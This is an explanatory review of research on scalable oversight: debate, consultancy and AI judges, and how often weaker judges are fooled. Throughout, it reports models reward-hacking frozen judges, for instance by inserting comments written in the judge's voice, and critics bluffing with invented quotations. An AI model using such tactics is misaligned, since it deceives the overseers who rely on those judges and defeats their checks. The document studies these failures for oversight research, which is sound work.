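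### Closing the gap in steps

If an overseer fails because the capability gap is too large, a developer could try to close the gap in several smaller steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether adding a step helps depends on which side the game favours. Suppose the target system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's and both slopes are 1. If an overseer wins half its games against a target of equal ability, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24 percent of the time, and both succeed only 6 percent of the time, so the extra step lowers the chance of success. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds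 50 percent of the time. Splitting the gap then raises the chance of success to 58 percent, because each step succeeds 76 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points, using the slopes from their games and the best number of steps for each game. It was 13.5 percent for Mafia, 51.7 percent for debate, 10.0 percent for code and 9.4 percent for the wargame. The debate figure is the highest but is barely better than random guessing, which would make the judge right half the time.

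These estimates depend on Chatbot Arena votes, which partly reflect style, and on models from early 2025 or earlier. Engels and colleagues also told the models to deceive instead of training them to, so the models had little opportunity to learn what a particular judge tends to miss.

### Training against one judge

When developers have no answer key for a task, they can use another model's verdicts as the reward. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model in training benefits from anything that raises the judge's score, including the judge's mistakes, and exploiting such mistakes is known as reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured how reward hacking develops and whether debate prevents it. (Kenton also led the 2024 study of weak judges.)

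Kenton and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. Flash Lite can solve about 66 percent of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it. In the judged runs, the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

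They compared three kinds of training:

- In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the share of favourable votes.
- In debate, a critic first writes a short objection, and its reward is the share of votes that the solver doesn't get. The same model learns both roles.
- In the third version, an answer checker replaces the judge, to show how well the model could do with perfect verdicts.

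The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the judge's performance as the correlation between its verdicts and the correct answers. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, so a judge can't score well just by accepting most solutions.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. The model's accuracy rose at first and then fell. With debate, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

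| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with critic | 74.74% |
| Answer checker | 77.30% |

Debate recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points (45 percent) between the judge alone and the answer checker. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they admit that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more than the two points because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so wouldn't know when to stop the baseline training.

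The judge's weights did not change throughout, so its decline in the baseline must have come from what the model learned to write. Among other things, the model learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

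A further experiment suggests that the model was learning more about the judge than about the problems. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the data. With the answer checker, the model did much better on problems it had trained on than on new ones. With the judge, the difference in reward was smaller, so the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be similar across questions.

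### A weaker judge and a longer debate

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline model learned to exploit this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, but the MCC still fell faster than with the normal judge and a critic.

Adding a third turn, in which the solver answers the critic, repaired most of the damage. With this turn, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's had with a single critique but fell at about the same rate, and the solver's accuracy was nearly as high. The extra turn did not help with the normal judge, which was already holding up well.

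The debates were less impressive than these results. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffing, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. In the third turn, the solver responded with bold text, capital letters and accusations.

A critic can also learn to exploit a judge's errors. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training will probably end in judge hacking. But 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle error properly, so the limits also reduce how much an honest critic can help.

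Being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones was not enough for the critic to convince the judge. The researchers used the correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change.

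### Is it the gap or the judge?

Weakening Flash Lite made the judge worse and also widened the gap between it and the model in training, and either change could explain the faster hacking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training small models against several judges on school mathematics problems. The main measure is the fooled fraction,

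h = (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training and F is the share it accepts later. The fraction is zero if training hasn't made the judge accept more wrong answers, and 1 if the judge now accepts all of them. The table gives the fooled fraction late in training for the four judges that both models trained against. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

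| Judge | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3B | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Dividing the squared differences as in the earlier worked table attributes about 96 percent of the total to judges, 3 percent to matchups and 1 percent to the models in training. Two small models from the same family may differ less than persuaders usually do, so the 1 percent figure is weak evidence about persuaders in general. But the judges clearly differed in how far a model could exploit them. The model's accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points in any of Wang's 12 pairings of model and judge, so most of the extra acceptance was undeserved.

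Wang also compared pairs with different gaps. The Qwen 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B model than the Qwen 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, yet its fooled fraction reached one half sooner, after about 26 training steps compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. Across all 12 pairs, the final fooled fraction correlated more strongly with the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69) than with the gap (−0.30).

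This favours the judge's own quality as the explanation, but Wang acknowledges that 12 pairs are too few to show that the two correlations really differ. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they assessed, so the results provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the persuader, the case that matters most for scalable oversight. A judge's size also does not reliably predict its quality. Against the 0.5B model, judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

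### Showing the answers to a fresh judge

The models in Wang's table each faced the judge they had trained against. To find out whether a model has learned to convince judges in general or only that one, an experimenter can show its answers to a judge it never trained against. The test has three steps:

1. Collect the model's wrong answers from before and after training.
2. Show both sets to the training judge and to the fresh judge.
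3. Compare how much acceptance rises with each.

If acceptance rises only for the training judge, the new failures are specific to that model and judge. If it also rises for the fresh judge, either the model has become more convincing in general or the two judges share the errors that the model learned to exploit.

The answers from before training are necessary because the fresh judge may be stricter or more lenient than the training judge. The fresh judge should also be about as capable as the training judge. A much better judge might reject the answers from after training because it can solve the problems itself, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the failures were specific to the original pair.

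*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports this kind of test. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on its own preferences. Zhou had it answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. Other judges then assessed its wrong answers. The last column of the table shows Wang's formula applied to these results.

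| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.20 |

Zhou concludes that the judges share a blind spot. That fits Gemma and the larger Qwen judges well, but it fits Llama much less well, since most of what worked on the training judge failed on Llama. However, these figures come from the mildest of three training runs. Across all three, the panel's acceptance rose to an average of 65 percent.

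Training against several judges at once made the problem worse. When Zhou rewarded the model for convincing the whole panel, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 percent. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent. Qwen3-14B is closely related to a judge on the panel, so it was not a fully independent test, but the result still suggests that training against a panel can produce arguments that also persuade judges outside it.

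Zhou's next experiment suggests that the failures persisted because the judges share a weakness, not because the answers had become very persuasive. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers when told only to recompute the problem, but it accepted just 1.2 percent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown. The same requirement lowered Llama's acceptance rate to 3.5 percent. The judges could already solve the problems but had tended to start from the answer they were shown.

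Committing to an answer first can correct a bad habit of judging, but it can't close a capability gap, so it works only if the judge can do the task. Qwen3-4B solves 93 percent of these problems itself when it reasons. A 1.7B judge's own solutions to programming problems were mostly wrong, and writing one first made it overrate the chosen programs slightly more.

Other fresh-judge tests have had mixed results. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled various Qwen judges. Answers from training against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18. Answers from training against the stronger Qwen judges worked somewhat better, at 0.07 to 0.36, though the highest values may be inflated because some of the answers were correct. Perhaps a weak judge makes many errors that other judges don't, which a model can exploit, whereas fooling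 a stronger judge takes methods that also work on other judges.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models against the small judges. When the judges didn't reason before scoring, the models trained against them kept scoring higher with their own judge but eventually scored lower with gpt-oss-120b, so the gains were specific to the pair.

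Models trained against judges that did reason also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b, but they did so by deceiving it. The small reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they unsurprisingly shared its errors. But the outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, a model based on the small Llama-3.1-8B won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

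### How independent is a fresh judge?

Language models make many of the same mistakes even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

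Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

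where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would have. On yes-or-no questions, for example, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is in each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges assess answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent.

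A persuader and judge can have a matchup effect without any adaptation, because a judge that shares the persuader's false belief will accept it without being persuaded. For this reason, Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against known answers. In a persuasion experiment, comparing against a baseline without arguments removes most of this effect.

Using several fresh judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

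*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges of this kind can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may be ambiguous items on which the judges weren't really wrong, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

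Choosing a judge from another family may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two judges both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 30 percent and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same 16.6 percent of false claims (0.09 + 0.36 × 0.21). Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces that share only to 14.5 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and replacing one judge with one that accepts 20 percent reduces it to 12.6 percent.

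Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations as averages within and between model families, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In pairs from the same family, both members accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent in pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for same-family pairs.

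A developer who wants a second judge to catch errors should therefore look first at how many false claims it accepts. But an experimenter running the fresh-judge test needs an independent judge, because one that shares the original judge's weaknesses can make a failure specific to a few related judges look like a general strength of the persuader. If the task has an answer key, the experimenter can measure ρ on the untrained model's answers before choosing the fresh judge.

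## Debates with two persuaders

In a debate, the judge hears two persuaders, so a wrong verdict has three possible causes. The dishonest debater (whichever defends the wrong answer) may have argued very well, the honest debater may have argued badly, or the judge may have heard a good argument and been unable to use it.

A win rate can't separate the first two causes. In the Elo formula, only the gap between two ratings matters, so a judge errs equally often whether the dishonest debater gains 100 points or the honest one loses 100. Khan and colleagues therefore gave each debater two ratings, C for debates in which it defends the correct answer and I for debates in which it defends the incorrect one. When debater 1 is honest and debater 2 is dishonest, the judge is right with probability

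1/(1 + 10^((I₂ − C₁)/400))

If the same model plays both sides, accuracy depends only on C − I, the advantage it gets from defending the truth. An advantage of 200 points gives 76 percent accuracy. If the model becomes 300 points better in both roles, the advantage stays the same and so does the accuracy, which fits the flat slope for debaters that Engels and colleagues found.

Both ratings still depend on the judge. To find out which party caused a failure, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other two the same.

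| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Replace the dishonest debater | How much the failure depends on a strong case for the wrong answer |
| Replace the honest debater or critic | How much it depends on a weak case for the right answer |
| Show the same transcripts to another judge | How well the judge uses what it hears |
| Remove the honest debater (consultancy) | What the opposition contributes |
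| Remove all the arguments | The errors the judge makes unaided |

The last two comparisons are both necessary, because debate's gain over consultancy is the sum of two differences:

debate − consultancy = (debate − no arguments) + (no arguments − consultancy)

The second difference is positive whenever a lone adviser makes the judge worse. Debate can then beat consultancy without helping the judge at all.

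### The 2024 experiments

Khan and colleagues varied both the debaters and the judges. Their model judges were right 48 percent of the time without help, 54 percent with a consultant and 76 percent with a debate. Human judges were right 60, 78 and 88 percent of the time. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate because their advantage from defending the truth grew. Of three model judges shown the same debates, the strongest was the most accurate at every level of debater skill.

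They also read the transcript behind every wrong verdict by a human judge. In debates, the most common fault was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations from the story. In consultancies, it was the judge's failure to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an earlier study by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) instead traced many judges' errors in human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. A missing quotation can be blamed on either the judge or the consultant, so even a careful reading of transcripts can't always settle who was at fault.

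The judges in these experiments couldn't read the story, so some of debate's benefit may have come simply from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested four judges on nine tasks, most of which gave the judge the same material as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it didn't always beat a judge working alone. On the text tasks without hidden material, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, did worse with a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.

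Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the AI system defended the answer it preferred. In consultancy, the system convinced judges about equally well whether its answer was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also accepted slightly fewer right ones. Stronger debaters improved accuracy less, and less consistently, than in the study by Khan and colleagues.

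After these two studies, debate looked clearly better than consultancy, and stronger debaters seemed more helpful than dangerous. But there was little evidence that debate helped a judge who already had access to all the information.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied that harder case with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. They used their proposer-and-critic format, with the same model in both roles. The table gives the critic's effect on the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy, in points out of 100. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the claims for itself when its verdict was correct.

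| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

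The first three gains are significant and the last two results are not. Elasky and colleagues explain the split by saying that the critic must provide a "usable advantage", which has two conditions:

1. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the answer alone.
2. The judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this ability alone can't explain why debate helped in only three.

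In the successful pairings, the critic lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and barely changed how often it rejected right ones. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals added nothing. For the larger Qwen pair, adding a second consultant instead of a critic raised the judge's score by only 2 points, which is within chance, so extra argument alone wasn't enough. Giving the same judge a simpler prompt improved its performance in consultancy and cut the critic's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

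Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings support only a hypothesis, and that the two conditions may just reflect how capable the models are. The experiment also can't show which failed condition prevented the gain, because the first mainly concerns the critic, the second concerns the judge, and they always failed together. Pairing each critic with each judge could separate the two. If gpt-oss-20B started to benefit with a better critic, its original critic was too weak, but if it went on summarising, the judge was the problem.

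The condition about checking also looks less secure after a later analysis. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) splits the judges' results by whether the critic was right. Recall here is roughly the share of answers that the judge labels correctly.

| Debater and judge | Drop in recall when the critic is wrong | Recall, critic right | Recall, critic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
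| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 41 points | 87.5% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 34 points | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25 points | 77.5% | 52.2% |

They infer from this that the judges are probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite prompts to verify the answer themselves. This seems to conflict with the first table, where Qwen3.5-35B checked the claims in 98 percent of the debates it judged correctly, but it may have checked much less often when the critic misled it.

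Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing the rows, because a better critic makes fewer mistakes and probably makes them on harder questions. The same selection effect weakens the comparison within each row. Questions the critic gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too, especially when both come from the same model family, so some of the drop would occur even if the judge ignored the critic. The fair baseline is the judge's verdicts on those same questions without a critic.

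The post also adds three pairings on mathematics, where comparing debate with the answer alone matters a great deal. The scores are macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beats consultancy by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pair, but 10.6 of those points only recover what the judge lost by hearing the consultant. For gpt-oss, the entire 6.4-point gain only recovers such a loss. The small Qwen3-4B judge does best with no arguments. On code and logic, by contrast, debate in the three successful pairings also beats showing the judge the answer alone, by 15 to 19 points.

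In the comments, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favour debate, because it penalises a judge that leans towards agreement. Elasky and colleagues replied with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones. A judge that guesses scores zero on it, however often it accepts answers, and the gains over consultancy remained significant. The commenter also objected that a critic that may agree with the proposer isn't an adversary, and the setup looked to him more like a grader with extra help. This objection is harder to answer, because nobody in these experiments had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. We can therefore learn a good deal from the results about weak critics and weak judges, but very little about strong dishonest debaters.

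### People and models as judges

Most of this evidence uses models in place of human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both human and model judges on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate.

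| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are significant. All the judges read debates from the same set, so differences between debaters can't explain why GPT-5.2 improved while Gemma fell to chance accuracy. Gemma could answer many of the questions correctly without the arguments, and reading them made it less accurate, which is about as clear a case of judge failure as these studies provide.

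The contrast between people and models is harder to interpret. Even after the debate, people were less accurate than all five of the larger models, which had known most of the answers from the start and had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. When they told models to hold a false belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent over the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 percent. But the prompt asked the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave good reasons, so a judge that didn't change its answer may just have been following instructions. Neither kind of model judge is much like a person who doesn't know the answer, because the ordinary models already knew most of the answers and the instructed ones were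 pretending not to.

The human result is also somewhat uncertain. People who talked to a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, so the debate group finished about 9 points higher. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, which is too few to distinguish a 9-point difference from chance. The debate group also happened to start 10 points lower, so some of its improvement may be a return to average after unlucky first guesses.

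Panels of people whose votes were weighted by confidence became more accurate after a debate, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. With the same weighting, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs rose only from 52.5 to 55.3 percent, which wasn't a significant change. Copies of one model that start with the same false belief tend to repeat the same mistake.

People's existing beliefs affect how much a second debater helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and had them judge factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. Overall, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy in the mainstream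 group and 5 points higher in the sceptical group, where the difference was not significant.

Mainstream judges seem to have been more susceptible to a lone consultant. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 61 percent of the time and sceptics did so 39 percent of the time. With two debaters, both groups finished at about 70 percent accuracy. Debate may remove a difference between judges that appears in consultancy, though the test of whether judges' beliefs changed the effect of the protocol was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

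Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges on the same claims. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the human judges, but it reached the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9 percent of cases. Two judges who are each right 70 percent of the time and make mistakes independently would agree in 58 percent of cases, so GPT-4o and the human judges score only about 0.24 on the κ scale that Goel and colleagues use for similarity. A model can therefore match people's average accuracy while making largely different mistakes, and a persuader that learns to exploit one kind of judge may not be able to exploit the other.

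Giving GPT-4o the demographic details and beliefs of the human participants raised its accuracy to about 78 percent but slightly lowered its agreement with them, to a κ of roughly 0.1. Rahman and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced AI. That may be right, but it also makes them worse stand-ins for people, since they overstate how well people would do. In their later work on debate as a training method, Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and the model it supervised had similar architectures and training data, so a person overseeing a much more capable system might fail in quite different ways.

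### Letting the advisers settle it

If a weak judge can't decide between two strong debaters, the debaters can try to resolve the disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. In each turn, the models look for the crux, the specific premise or step they disagree on, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

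The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with debate. One of the two proposed answers was always correct, so guessing between them would have been right about half the time. When the judges read explanations that the two advisers had written independently, they were right 57.0 percent of the time. The advisers and judges were the same in each case, so the debate format itself seems to have lowered accuracy by several points.

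The new method works by taking most of the decision away from the judge. The advisers agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted their shared answer at least 99.5 percent of the time. Given the same questions and advisers, the two judges' accuracy differed by less than 4 points, compared with up to 22 points in debate. The method outperformed debate most with the weakest judges, by 6.3 points in a test with one pair of advisers. Two stronger tiers of judge did better with debate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

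A wrong verdict under this method therefore nearly always means that the two advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Whether the judge is weak or strong hardly matters. A judge that always followed the more accurate adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than with the discussion.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest. A dishonest adviser would only have to persuade the other adviser, because the judge would almost certainly accept whatever they agreed on. Jiang and colleagues tested no human judges, and a person might not defer so completely. If people questioned the consensus more, they could catch some of the traps, but they could also reject many correct answers.

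### When fact-checking helps the dishonest debater

An experiment with debates about three fictional continents suggests that being able to verify some of what the debaters say does not necessarily help a judge. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had a full description of each continent and argued for opposite answers. The judge, either the same 70B model or a smaller Llama 3 8B, did not see the descriptions but could ask a fact-checker (another copy of the 70B model) a limited number of yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won across 318 debates.

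| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each judge's failure rate was 7.5 points higher with two questions than with none. Only the protocol had changed. The judges were no less capable, and they read the same transcripts each time, so the debaters can't have caused the increase.

But the two judges went wrong in different ways. The 70B judge got some debates right without questions and wrong with them. In about 60 percent of these, it had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had called the statement false. In one case, according to the description, a party had paid a penalty, and the judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute". The description didn't mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have replied that the text didn't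 address the point, but it answered no. The judge then counted this answer against the honest debater.

About 80 percent of the 8B judge's new errors had another cause. The judge asked the fact-checker about a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, then treated the fact-checker's correct confirmation as support for the debater's whole case.

A more careful fact-checker would therefore remove many of the 70B judge's new failures but few of the 8B judge's. The 8B judge would need help choosing its questions or reasoning from the replies. Allowing many more questions may also work, since the 70B judge made no errors in 39 debates with 20 questions each, but the 8B judge ran out of room for that many.

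## What a share of variance does and does not show

In the donation tournament, differences between holders accounted for 47 percent of the variance and differences between requesters for 2 percent. Sadab and colleagues describe such a split as "the number a defender needs in order to decide where to spend effort". Applied to oversight, the reasoning would go like this:

1. Differences between judges account for most of the variance in failure rates.
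2. The party whose differences account for most of the variance causes most of the failures.
3. The party that causes most of the failures is the one to fix.
4. So developers should fix the judges.

The first premise may well hold in some experiments but not others. The second rests on confusing differences between failure rates with the failures themselves, and the third leaves out what a developer can change.

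Geneticists and philosophers have argued about this kind of inference for half a century, usually in the context of heritability, the share of the variance in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. The calculation is the same, with genes and environments in place of judges and persuaders. Because IQ scores seemed highly heritable, some people concluded that spending more on education would do little to raise them. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin argued that this conclusion doesn't follow.

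### The same rule with different agents

Apart from its very small matchup effects, the three-by-three table worked out earlier follows a simple rule:

failure rate = 40 + persuader effect + judge effect

The judge effects were −30, 0 and +30 points and the persuader effects were −5, 0 and +5, so judges accounted for 97 percent of the variance. If another experimenter recruited three judges with effects of −5, 0 and +5 and three persuaders with effects of −30, 0 and +30, persuaders would account for 97 percent of the variance and judges for 3 percent, even though arguments would work on judges by the same rule as before.

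Lewontin calls the analysis of variance "local" because its result depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population. A factor can have a small share of the variance because the outcome hardly responds to it or because the factor hardly varied in the sample, and the analysis can't distinguish between these causes.

A large share of variance can be misleading, as the disease phenylketonuria (PKU) shows. *Educational note* explains that PKU requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. If everyone in a population eats such a diet, genes account for all the variance in who becomes ill, yet changing the diet prevents the illness. Lewontin uses inherited diseases of this kind to show that a trait can be 100 percent heritable and still be easy to change.

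Something similar is probably true of the donation game. Sadab and colleagues ran no games without a request, but a holder told to keep its money would presumably give nothing if nobody asked. In that case, requests were a cause of every donation. The requesters' share of the variance is so small because they all asked, and did so about equally well.

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, describes this as confusing the variance of an outcome with its level. (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance.) He proposes to measure a cause by comparing the level of the outcome when the cause is present with its level under a stated alternative, while everything else stays the same. Judge susceptibility, as defined earlier, is already such a measure. If three persuaders each raise a judge's failure rate from 5 to 40 percent, persuasion is responsible for 35 percentage points, but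 the persuaders' share of the variance is zero.

When effects aren't additive, a persuader's average effect also depends on how common each kind of judge is. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, make the general point that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. In case C of the first section, the strong persuader's advantage over the weak one was 10 points with the careful judge and 50 with the careless one. Its average advantage is therefore 14 points if nine in ten judges are careful, and 46 if nine in ten are careless.

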